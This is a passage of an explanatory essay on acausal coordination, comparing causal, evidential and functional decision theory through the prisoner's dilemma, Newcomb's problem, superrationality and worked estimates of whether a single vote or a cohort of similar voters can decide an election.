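# Acausal coordination in everyday life: voting, cooperation without contact, and AI systems

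## What does it mean to coordinate without any contact?

Acausal coordination is a way for separate agents to reach a joint outcome without any contact or influence on one another. Each agent reasons from its own choice to the choices of similar agents. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and the standard everyday example is voting. A voter in a large election considers staying at home, since one ballot will almost certainly not decide who wins, but she votes because she thinks, "If everyone thought like me, nobody would vote."

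It is not clear what kind of reason that is. It is wrong as a forecast, because her staying at home would not change how anyone else votes. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the example of an election with 50,220 votes for one candidate and 50,833 for the other, where one more ballot for the loser makes 50,221 and changes nothing else. She might intend a moral test, on which an act is wrong if things would go badly were everyone to do it. Or she might be treating her own decision as evidence. Thousands of other people can follow the reasoning that nearly kept her at home as easily as she can, so if it persuades her, it has probably persuaded many of them. Her staying at home would then be evidence of lower turnout among people like her than if she voted. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act, and they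 mostly argue about it using two puzzles that are simpler than an election.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who tried it on two colleagues in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which two suspects sit in separate cells and each may confess or keep silent. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent.

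In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates (keeps silent) or defects (confesses). The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is for mutual defection, and S (sucker) is for cooperating against a defector. Defecting dominates cooperating, meaning it gives a higher payoff whichever move the other player makes. In the one-shot version, the game is played only once, so neither player can return a favour or take revenge.

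Nozick (1969) published the other puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor has gone, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

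Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the million is either there or not, and either way two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. She also defects in the prisoner's dilemma, even against a twin who thinks exactly as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with the twin "auspicious but not efficacious," meaning that it is a sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

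Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. Given that a follower of EDT takes one box, her expected winnings are $990,000. Given that she takes both, they are $11,000, because the opaque box is then almost certainly empty. So she takes one. In the prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates with a near-twin but defects against somebody whose choice has nothing to do with hers.

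Logical decision theory (LDT) is a newer family of views which hold that you should choose as if you were deciding what your decision procedure outputs everywhere it runs. The best-known member is functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets it out at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends it in a philosophy journal. A follower of FDT asks "how this very course of reasoning should conclude" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). She takes one box because an accurate predictor must have worked out what her procedure would produce, and she cooperates with her twin because the twin is running the same procedure.

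EDT and FDT agree in both puzzles, so the difference between them needs a third case. Imagine a world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A follower of standard EDT gives up cigarettes, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke. (Some refined versions of EDT also permit smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these versions then favour taking both boxes.)

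On the FDT view, the predictor differs from the lesion because its forecast depends on the same computation as the choice. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, and neither has to influence the other. If both are also pink, their colors are merely correlated, since one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model. Under EDT, a voter therefore takes into account anyone whose choice correlates with hers, while under LDT she takes into account only people whose choices come from relevantly similar reasoning.

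The distinction creates a problem for FDT. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it had produced something else is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 made some other number. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also admits that FDT raises new conceptual problems.

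### Lewis's argument and the 0.5005 threshold

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are really one. He gave the prisoners money instead of jail terms. Each may take a thousand dollars, which counts as defecting, or leave it. Each also receives a million if, and only if, the other leaves the thousand alone. One player's winnings then look like this:

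| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem has the same four payoffs, with the prediction in place of the other player. Lewis linked the two problems by removing inessential details. The prediction need not come first, as long as the chooser cannot influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that *could* have been used to predict the choice. The ideal process would be to build a replica of the chooser, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica may be imperfect, and the most readily available imperfect replica of a person is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

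How good does the replica have to be? Write *c* for the chance that the other player makes the same choice as oneself. A follower of EDT compares two sums:

- Cooperate: 1,000,000 × *c* + 0 × (1 − *c*)
- Defect: 1,000 × *c* + 1,001,000 × (1 − *c*)

The second simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*c*. Cooperating is better when 2,000,000*c* > 1,001,000, that is, when *c* > 0.5005. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, which extends Lewis's argument to elections, gives the derivation in this form. Lewis gave a general formula for this threshold, (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

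Matching by pure luck has a chance of 0.5, so this looks like almost no similarity at all. Lewis's *c*, though, is the average of the chance of a match if one cooperates and the chance of a match if one defects. Suppose a player believes that nine people in ten cooperate, whatever she does. By her estimate, she has a 0.9 chance of matching if she cooperates and a 0.1 chance if she defects. The average is 0.5, so if she follows EDT she defects, despite her confidence that most people will cooperate. For EDT to recommend cooperating, she must think the other player is more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects, and with these payoffs the difference must exceed a tenth of a percentage point.

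The threshold also depends a good deal on the payoffs. With prizes of $5, $3, $1 and $0 instead of Lewis's four, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5/7, or about 0.71, which is high to expect a stranger to meet.

Defenders of CDT reply that *c* is the wrong number to use. A prisoner can't influence the other's choice, so he should treat it as already fixed, with some probability *p* that the other cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000 × *p*, and defecting is worth 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. Lewis agreed that defecting was rational, however alike the two prisoners were and however certain they were of deciding alike. Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. If a double in the other half of the universe is bound to throw a stone whenever I throw one, Leslie argued, then throwing a stone here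 is as good a way of getting one thrown there as causing it would be. Leslie called this "quasi-causing."

The most common objection to CDT is that twins who follow it get a thousand dollars each, while twins who follow EDT or FDT get a million each. The standard defence is that the million was never available to the CDT twins, who made the best of a poor situation, whereas the other twins were in a good situation and each gave up an extra thousand dollars.

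In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) adds that the complaint can also be made against EDT. In a guessing game against a demon that predicts the player's strategy, a follower of EDT averages 42 points and a follower of one version of CDT averages 127. If lower average winnings in one problem were enough to refute a theory, EDT would be refuted too. Weatherson leaves open whether supporters of FDT can still use the argument, since they judge whole ways of deciding rather than single acts.

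Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Anyone who justifies voting by what it reveals about similar voters therefore relies on a premise that many philosophers reject.

### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reached the cooperative answer in a different way. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to send back one letter, C or D, as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. The prizes for each pairing were the same $5, $3, $1 and $0 as above. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone sent C, but only $19 if everyone sent D.

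Hofstadter argued that if reasoning determines an answer, everyone who reasons well will find it, just as a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Good reasoners will therefore either all choose C or all choose D. Each player prefers the $57 from all C to the $19 from all D, so each sends C. Hofstadter called players who think this way, and who count on one another to do so, superrational. Superrationality is the view that equally rational players in a symmetric game should expect to choose alike and pick the best shared choice.

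That assumes the players all face the same situation and see that they do. It also assumes they decide by reason alone, setting aside guilt and decency. Each must be rational and must also rely on the others being rational, on the others relying on everyone else, and so on without end.

Hofstadter saw how easily this kind of coordination could fail. In a variant invented by his friend Bob Wolf, each player who pushes a button gets a sure $100, but if nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone pushes, those who didn't get nothing. A player who feels a slight doubt realises that the others probably feel it too, which is a reason for more doubt, and soon pushing seems the only sensible choice.

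Fourteen of the friends who received the letters defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the cooperators had not used the argument. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

The argument for superrationality also has a gap. A follower of CDT can agree that all good reasoners reach the same answer and hold that the answer is D. Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, lost sleep over the problem but could see no way around the fact that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Preferring $57 to $19 settles the choice only if a player may treat her own choice as standing in for everyone's, and CDT and its rivals disagree about whether she may.

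Hofstadter's argument also covers fewer cases than evidential decision theory (EDT). His players choose alike because they are all rational. Lewis noted that two people might also be prone to the same sorts of irrationality, and a follower of EDT could rely on that similarity just as well.

### Three ways of acting alike

When a million similar people vote, an observer can't tell from their behavior alone why they voted. There are at least three possible explanations, and only one fits the definition of acausal coordination.

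People may act alike because of a common cause, without thinking about one another. Hofstadter imagines two counties, one in New Hampshire and one in California, whose results match in election after election. Nobody would conclude that one county influenced the other, because similar people under similar pressures vote in similar ways, even if no voter in either county has heard of the other.

People may coordinate without contact by following a shared rule. Those who learned as children that good citizens vote, and who vote for that reason, will turn out together. They may think hard about the rule, such as whether it covers local elections, but they don't treat their own choices as evidence of what other people are doing.

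Or they may infer others' choices from their own, like the voter at the start. She thinks people who reason as she does will probably make the same choice, so she compares the result if they all vote with the result if they all stay home, and votes because of that comparison.

One way to tell these voters apart is to ask what each would do if she became convinced that nobody else decides for reasons like hers. The habitual voter and the rule-follower would still vote. The voter who reasons from her own choice to other people's would lose that reason for voting, though she might find another.

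Thinking about similar people is not enough for coordination, either. One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. Assuming he was typical, he concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then worked out that his best reply to six or seven cooperators was to defect. Buresh used his own mind as a sample to predict what the others would do, but he did not coordinate with them, because he did not treat his final decision as further evidence about theirs.

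In the strict sense, agents coordinate acausally only if they reach their joint outcome because each infers the others' choices from its own. A common cause or a shared rule is not enough by itself, although either may make them similar enough for this reasoning to work.

Some writers use the term more widely, and LDT gives them a reason to. If the same procedure produces two choices, those choices are linked whether or not anyone notices, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum without modeling each other. People can also follow a rule without doing the reasoning behind it. For example, someone might work out that people like them had better all vote, and pass on only the instruction to vote. On this wider use, it is easy to claim that humans coordinate acausally all the time.

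The wider use is too broad. Two identical machines that print "vote" regardless of input would count as coordinating, and so would two neighbours who have never thought about the matter. In the strict sense, saying that people coordinate is a claim about how they reach their decisions, and evidence about those people could show it to be wrong.

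## Is a vote worth casting for its own effect?

When deciding whether to vote, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what her own ballot causes. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs showed that, on this reasoning, a rational citizen who cares only about her own interests should usually stay at home, because voting takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result. Millions of people vote anyway, a mismatch that political scientists call the paradox of voting.

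William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, two political scientists, gave the argument its standard form in 1968:

R = pB − C + D

- R is the net reward from voting. A rational citizen votes if it is above zero.
- p is the pivotal probability, the chance that her one vote changes who wins.
- B is how much better off she would be if her candidate won instead of the other.
- C is the cost of voting, including the trip, the queue and any time she spends learning about the candidates.
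- D is whatever she gets from the act of voting itself, chiefly the satisfaction of doing her duty as a citizen.

Without D, voting doesn't seem worth the effort. Suppose her candidate's victory would be worth $100 to her and one vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the race. Then the expected benefit, pB, is a tenth of a cent, which is too little to justify the walk to the polling place.

The duty term, D, makes voting worthwhile in the calculus, perhaps too easily. Ordeshook (2006), looking back on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, recalled the worry that it had turned rationality into a tautology: "rational people voted because, with D, we assumed they were rational." He replied that nobody makes this complaint about a growling stomach as a reason for entering a restaurant. His reply is fair if a sense of duty can be detected without inferring it from the vote itself, and surveys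 do ask about it.

But D has nothing to do with who wins. *Utilitarianism and Voting*, an essay by the philosopher Zach Barnett, lists several popular reasons of this kind, such as expressing a preference or avoiding complicity in a government's wrongs, and notes that they can apply even if a vote has no chance of affecting the result. To tell whether a vote is worth casting for its own effect, we have to set D to zero and ask whether pB can exceed C.

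### How likely is one vote to decide an election?

Suppose an election has a million voters. Forecasters' best guess is a tie, but their uncertainty about the final margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 40,000 votes. This means they see about a two-in-three chance that the winner's lead will be under 40,000.

One more vote can break a tie, or it can turn a one-vote defeat into a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, each of these is worth half a victory, so the chance of changing who wins is about equal to the height of the bell curve at a margin of zero. That height is roughly 0.4 divided by the standard deviation:

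p ≈ 0.4 / 40,000 = 1 in 100,000

Suppose instead that the forecasters expect one candidate to win by 80,000 votes, or 54% to 46%. The height at zero shrinks by a factor of e^(−m²/2σ²), where m is the expected gap and σ is the standard deviation. Here the gap is two standard deviations, so the factor is e^(−2), or 0.135, and p is about 1 in 740,000. The underdog wins such a race only about once in 44 times, but one vote is still about one-seventh as likely to decide it as to decide the even race.

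The size of the electorate affects p more regularly. If the uncertainty stays the same in percentage terms, ten times as many voters makes p a tenth as large. With ten million voters, for example, the standard deviation is 400,000 votes and p in an even race is 1 in a million.

A standard deviation of 40,000 votes is four percentage points of the margin, which is realistic for American elections. Just before the presidential election, Gelman (2024), in *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing*, calculated that a 0.4% shift in a candidate's vote share changed the chance of winning by about ten percentage points. That implies a standard deviation of roughly three points in the margin.

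A common shortcut, the binomial model, leaves out this uncertainty and produces absurd answers. It treats each voter as an independent toss of a coin whose bias matches the polls. With a million voters and a fair coin, the margin has a standard deviation of only 1,000 votes, and an exact tie occurs about once in 1,250 elections. If each voter instead has a 50.5% chance of choosing the favourite, the favourite's expected lead is 10,000 votes, or ten standard deviations, and the chance of a tie drops below one in a trillion trillion. Under the forecast with a standard deviation of 40,000 votes, the same lead would reduce p by about 3%.

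The political philosopher Jason Brennan used the binomial model in an influential example against voting. He imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, an electorate of 122,293,322 and a 50.5% chance that any given voter supports her. The expected value of a vote for her is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, showed that under the same model the trailing candidate, one percentage point behind, would have about the same chance of winning or tying as a one-in-a-million event has of happening 442 times in a row. Real candidates come back from one point behind quite often, so Brennan's number is an artefact of the model.

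### Estimates for American presidential elections

A ballot changes the result of a US presidential election only if it decides the voter's state and that state's electoral votes decide the election. The probability of this is the chance of a near-tie in the state multiplied by the chance that the state is decisive if it is nearly tied.

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan estimated in 2007 that a voter in a swing state has about a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, a figure that *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes as somewhat optimistic. For the 2008 election, *What is the probability your vote will make a difference* (Gelman, 2008) estimated the same chance for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and an average of one in 60 million nationwide.

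Estimates for 2024 were higher. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, in which one extra percentage point of margin in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning the presidency by about two points. Dividing 0.02 by 68,000 gives each vote there a 1 in 3.4 million chance of deciding the election. By the same method, the chance was 1 in 6 million for a vote in a typical swing state and about 1 in 28 million for a random American vote.

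Those figures date from about two months before the election. When Neyman repeated the exercise a week before polling day, he got about 1 in 1 million for Pennsylvania, because the race there was still close and there was less time for it to change. Another forecaster, commenting on his post, independently reached 1 in 874,000. With 99% of Pennsylvania's ballots counted, Donald Trump led there by about 129,000 votes, so no single vote came close to deciding the result. That margin doesn't show the estimates were wrong, because they describe what a voter can know beforehand, and nearly every vote turns out not to be decisive.

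People also overestimate a vote's chance of deciding an election when they judge it by the final margin, because nobody knows in advance which states will matter. Joe Biden's win in 2020 rested on 42,918 votes across three states, which can make it seem that each swing-state vote has something like a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding an election. In 2016, as Neyman points out, a volunteer who followed the best forecast might have gone to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

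### Counting everyone's benefit

So far B has been the voter's own benefit, which makes even a one-in-a-million chance worth almost nothing. The calculation changes if she cares about how the result affects other people. Suppose that in the election with a million voters, those voters are the whole population, and the better candidate would be worth an average of $100 to each of them. Electing that candidate is then worth $100 million in total.

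| Expected gap | Chance that one vote decides | Expected benefit to the voter alone | Expected benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |
| 80,000 votes | 1 in 740,000 | about 0.01 cents | $135 |
| 200,000 votes | 1 in 27 billion | practically zero | 0.4 cents |

If voting takes $30 worth of her time, it is well worth doing in the first two races. This remains true in a larger electorate, because with ten times as many people, her chance of deciding the race is a tenth as large, but ten times as many people benefit if she does.

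Barnett makes this argument without assuming a bell curve. His voter cares about everybody's interests equally, and he accepts that voting would hardly ever be rational for someone wholly selfish. He shows that her vote is worth its cost if two conditions hold:

- Stakes: the average benefit per person, b, is more than twice the cost of voting, c.
- Chances: the probability of a decisive vote, d, is at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens.

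Barnett calls a vote decisive if it makes or breaks a tie, so d is about twice the p used above, and he halves the benefit to compensate. The expected benefit is ½ × b × N × d. If d is at least 1/N, this is at least ½b, which is more than c if b is more than 2c.

He thinks important elections often meet the stakes condition. The US government raises about $10,000 per citizen in taxes each year, so a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently would provide a benefit of $500 per citizen. Showing that d is at least 1/N is harder, and requires two assumptions about the forecast. The first is that an exact tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the favourite loses. The second is that, if the favourite fails to get a majority, there is at least an even chance that she finishes within ten points of her opponent. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, the favourite finished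 within ten points in eleven of the twelve upsets he found.

If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning and a million other people vote, there is at least a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible vote counts, and a tie is at least as likely as any of the others. So the chance of a tie is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million.

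If the underdog's chance is 50%, the same reasoning gives at least 5/N. The true figure can be much higher than these minimums. In the bell-curve example, d is about 20/N for the even race. For Brennan's $33 billion candidate, the minimum of 1/N makes a vote worth at least $134.92 to the public.

### Objections

Some people find it hard to take a one-in-a-hundred-million chance seriously, whatever the arithmetic. Barnett admits he feels this too, but he borrows a reply from Derek Parfit. If engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk, they would build nuclear reactors with many parts that each had that chance of failing catastrophically on any given day, and one would soon fail. This is a good argument against ignoring small chances as a general policy. It is less helpful to someone who faces such a chance only once every four years, though she too is one of a great many people taking it.

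A single vote could still change the result of a large election even if a close count led to recounts and lawsuits. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* mentions the worry that courts would decide the result instead. Suppose that in the million-voter race any margin under 500 votes goes to court, and that a candidate's chance of winning there rises steadily from 0 if she is 500 behind to 1 if she is 500 ahead. One more vote then improves her chance by only 1 in 1,000. But the count is about 1,000 times more likely to land somewhere in that range than on one exact margin, so the overall chance that one vote changes the result is still 1 in 100,000. The same holds if the judges are biased and always favour her opponent in a close race, because the vote that matters is then the one that gets her 500 ahead. Courts would undermine the argument only if they ignored the votes altogether.

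*The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* (Liron and Enoch, 2023) disputes the assumption that a tie is at least as likely as any worse result for the favourite. Suppose the polls put a candidate at 52%, but pollsters may have missed a whole group of voters, in which case she is heading for 48%. Then 52% and 48% could each be more likely than 50%. A terrorist attack just before polling day, or a religious leader telling 4% of the electorate how to vote, could have a similar effect.

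How much this weakens Barnett's argument depends on how sure the forecasters would be once they knew which situation they were in. In the million-voter election, 52% or 48% of the vote means a lead or a deficit of 40,000 votes. If the standard deviation in each case is still 40,000, one vote has about a 1 in 165,000 chance of deciding the race, which is high enough for the argument to work. If it is only 10,000, the chance drops to about 1 in 75 million, and the argument fails. Forecasts that precise are rare. Liron and Enoch give evidence that the assumption sometimes fails in this way, but say that they don't know how often.

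They also consider the reply that voters rarely know about such gaps in the forecast. They tentatively suggest that uncertainty about the shape of a forecast may differ in kind from ordinary uncertainty about the result. But a voter calculating an expected value still needs a single probability of a tie. If she doesn't know where the unlikely results lie, averaging over the possibilities smooths out the gaps. The objection is therefore strongest for a voter with specific knowledge of her own election.

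A more serious problem is that she may be wrong about which candidate is better. If she has a probability q of being right, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, the expected benefit is multiplied by 2q − 1. If q is 60%, the $1,000 vote is worth $200. At 50% it is worth nothing, and below that she does more good by staying at home. Brennan and Christopher Freiman raise this objection to optimistic accounts of voting, including Barnett's. An essay in Berfrois concludes that citizens who won't do the work of becoming good voters shouldn't vote.

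Barnett sets this aside by assuming a well-informed voter, so his conclusion applies only to people who have good grounds for their choice. This is a significant restriction, because supporters of both candidates can do the same calculation and each find a large public benefit, and they can't both be right. A voter who notices this needs some reason to think she is a better judge than the millions who disagree with her. But in a close race with high stakes, she doesn't need to be certain, only somewhat more reliable than a coin toss.

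### Safe states

The argument is weakest where one side is sure to win. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), a blog post published the day before that year's presidential election, replied to Barnett that a voter can decide the result in her state without changing who becomes president, and that in many states the chance of an upset is far lower than in any of Barnett's examples. The forecast cited in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* put Biden's share of the New Jersey vote between 56% and 64% and his chance of winning the state well above 99%.

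In the last row of the table, a result of 60% to 40% among a million voters is a gap of 200,000 votes, or five standard deviations, and one vote is worth less than half a cent to the whole population. Bell curves are unreliable so far from the middle, and a forecast that allowed for more surprises would give a higher figure, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to cover the cost of the trip.

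A voter in New Jersey may have other reasons to vote. The ballot usually includes other contests, some of them close. A commenter on Neyman's post also suggests that parties look at the margin of victory when they choose their next candidates and policies, so a vote can have some influence without deciding a contest. This is possible, but nobody has a good estimate of how much effect one vote would have.

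If only the presidency is at stake, the causal defence gives most people in safe states little reason to vote, however much they care about others, yet millions of them vote anyway. It also doesn't support the argument "If everyone thought like me, nobody would vote." A follower of CDT can reply that if everyone else stayed at home, her vote would decide the election and she should cast it. But other people do vote, so she only adds one vote to their total, and in New Jersey one more vote is worth less than a cent. The votes of everyone deciding on the same grounds could together be worth a great deal, but pB includes only the effect of her own.

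## What changes if a voter counts similar voters?

Yudkowsky uses two close elections to show that counting each vote only for its own effect has an odd result. If Kang beats Kodos by 8,001 votes to 8,000, each of Kang's supporters can say that she decided the election, because Kodos would have won if she had switched her vote. If Kang wins by 8,003 to 8,000, none of them can say so, although together they elected Kang.

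People who say "If everyone thought like me, nobody would vote" often seem to have the whole group in mind. Spelled out, their reasoning might go like this:

1. Many supporters of my candidate are deciding whether to vote on roughly the same grounds as I am.
2. If those grounds persuade me to vote, they have probably persuaded many of the others. If they persuade me to stay at home, many of the others are probably staying at home too.
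3. Together, those votes could change who wins.
4. So my candidate is more likely to win given that I vote than given that I don't.
5. If that difference is worth more to me than the trip costs, I should vote.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept every step but the last, which she rejects because her vote doesn't cause the difference. The people in step 1 are her cohort, meaning those whose decisions correlate with hers because they decide on similar grounds.

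### The evidentialist argument

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* puts the argument formally. Let W be one complete way that things could turn out, and V(W) its value. To score an act A, both theories add up the values of all the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, but they use different probabilities:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): the sum of V(W) × P(W | A), where P(W | A) is the probability of W given that she does A.
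- CDT: the sum of V(W) × P(A □→ W), where P(A □→ W) is the probability that W would happen if she were to do A.

A standard example shows the difference. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, since Kennedy was shot. But it doesn't follow that if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. EDT uses the first kind of "if" and CDT uses the second.

For a voter who cares only about who wins and what the trip costs her, the EDT rule is to vote when

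B × [P(win | vote) − P(win | stay at home)] > C

This is Riker and Ordeshook's comparison of pB with C, with the bracket in place of p. The bracket includes both the chance that her own ballot decides the result and whatever her decision indicates about other people's ballots.

Counting similar voters makes the biggest difference in safe states. The paper's voter lives in New Jersey, where Daisy, much the better candidate, is sure to beat Donald. Even news about other New Jersey voters is of little use to her. But people who resemble her in age, education and politics also live in swing states. If whatever gets her to the polls gets them there too, Daisy is more likely to become president given that the New Jersey voter votes.

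The 2024 forecast for Pennsylvania, in which 68,000 extra votes raised the Democratic candidate's chance of winning by two percentage points, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a New Jersey Democrat should expect 680 more votes for her candidate in Pennsylvania if she votes than if she doesn't. Then her candidate's chance of winning is 0.02 percentage points higher if she votes, or 1 in 5,000, compared with about 1 in 28 million for a random American's own ballot. The 680 is made up, and the argument is only as good as the evidence for a number like it.

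She also has to know about the connection. If her choice is correlated with other people's but she has no idea that it is, voting may be right given the objective probabilities, but it isn't right given what she believes. According to the paper, many voters have at least a rough idea that their own choices indicate what others will do.

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, had already argued more briefly that EDT can justify voting in a national election. The argument is part of a discussion of the prisoner's dilemma in chapter 4. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on that chapter, versions of the prisoner's dilemma are the only realistic cases in which Ahmed thinks EDT and CDT disagree, and neither theory's answer to them is obviously wrong. So Ahmed's argument gives followers of EDT a reason to vote, but it isn't meant to convert followers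 of CDT.

*Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of a later collection, reports a more basic doubt from one contributor, José Luis Bermúdez. A realistic chooser can gather the available evidence before she acts, and Bermúdez thinks her act then gives her no new evidence. If so, the extra part of the bracket is zero, and EDT and CDT agree.

### Deciding for the whole cohort

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes the rival theories as different ways of imagining a world in which the agent acts differently. CDT changes as little as possible, EDT changes a great deal, and functional decision theory (FDT) is somewhere in between. When a voter who follows CDT imagines staying home, they remove only their own ballot. A voter who follows FDT, or logical decision theory (LDT) more generally, also removes the ballots of everyone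 whose decision came from the same reasoning.

Yudkowsky defends the LDT version with an analogy from arithmetic. Anyone who has to imagine that 91 is prime should at least imagine it being prime every time. Similarly, if 900 other people use nearly the same procedure as a voter to decide whether to vote, it makes little sense for her to imagine the procedure giving her one answer and them another. A voter who follows CDT can reply that she was imagining only whether one person walks to a polling place, not what any procedure outputs.

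On this view, a voter is in effect deciding for her whole cohort. Yudkowsky, in *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, concludes that she should weigh the total burden of the cohort's voting against its total consequences. This comparison may not favour voting if the cohort is too small, the race too lopsided or the candidates too much alike.

Nobody has worked out exactly who belongs to the cohort, since no two people run the same procedure. Yudkowsky suggests that a voter may belong to two cohorts, a large one for deciding whether to vote and a smaller one for deciding whom to vote for. The distinction could matter a lot, because the large cohort might include supporters of the other candidate, whose extra votes would cancel some of the benefit.

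People who vote *because* they have read about LDT also pose a puzzle. If their decisions are correlated only with one another's, there are so few of them that they might as well stay at home. Yudkowsky suggests instead that LDT only removes an objection to voting. Someone who was inclined to vote for the ordinary reasons, but decided against it because of CDT, goes back to deciding as most people do and rejoins their cohort.

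### A cohort of 200,000

In the election with a million voters, the uncertainty about the margin again has a standard deviation of 40,000 votes. Suppose that the cohort is 200,000 voters who support the same candidate and are fully correlated, so that either all of them vote or none do. Real voters are far less similar than this, but the extreme case is the easiest to calculate.

If the other 800,000 voters are expected to divide evenly, the candidate has a 50% chance of winning without the cohort. With it, her expected lead is 200,000 votes, or five standard deviations, and she is almost certain to win. The cohort adds 50 percentage points to her chance, an average of 2.5 in a million for each of its 200,000 members. A single extra vote in an even race adds 10 in a million.

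If a candidate is expected to lose by 80,000 votes without the cohort, its 200,000 votes give her an expected lead of 120,000 and raise her chance of winning from 2.3% to 99.9%. That increase averages 4.9 in a million per member, compared with 1.35 in a million for one vote on its own.

| Candidate's position without the cohort | Her chance of winning without it | Her chance with it | Effect per member | Effect of one vote on its own |
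|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | nearly 100% | 2.5 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 80,000 behind | 2.3% | 99.9% | 4.9 in a million | 1.35 in a million |
| 200,000 behind | nearly 0% | 50% | 2.5 in a million | 1 in 27 billion |

So counting the cohort does not always strengthen the case for voting. The effect per member is the average value of the 200,000 ballots, added one at a time. In the even race, the first few ballots are worth 10 in a million each. Each new ballot is worth less as the candidate pulls ahead, and the last ones are worth practically nothing, so the average is lower than the value of the first. When she starts 80,000 behind, the early ballots are worth little and the ones that carry her through the tie are worth the most, so the average is higher than the value of the first.

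The average value per vote cannot exceed 10 in a million, which is the value of a vote in a dead heat. If a voter already expects a dead heat, counting her cohort can therefore only lower the value of her vote. The gains come in races that look lopsided.

The last column applies only if the rest of the cohort stays at home, but a voter who has read the polls may well expect them to vote. If they do, and the other 800,000 voters are evenly divided, the result is 600,000 to 400,000, which is the 60–40 race of the previous section. For her, considering the cohort's votes together instead of one at a time raises the figure from 1 in 27 billion to 2.5 in a million, which makes votes that looked pointless look worthwhile.

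### Whose costs count?

Dividing the effect by 200,000 is right for someone who cares about everybody equally. Suppose again that the better candidate is worth $100 to each of a million people and that voting costs $30 worth of time. In the even race, the cohort's turnout is worth half of $100 million, or $50 million, and costs its members $6 million. That is $250 of benefit and $30 of cost per member. An unselfish follower of EDT must count the full $6 million too, because if she votes, she learns that 199,999 other people have also given up their time.

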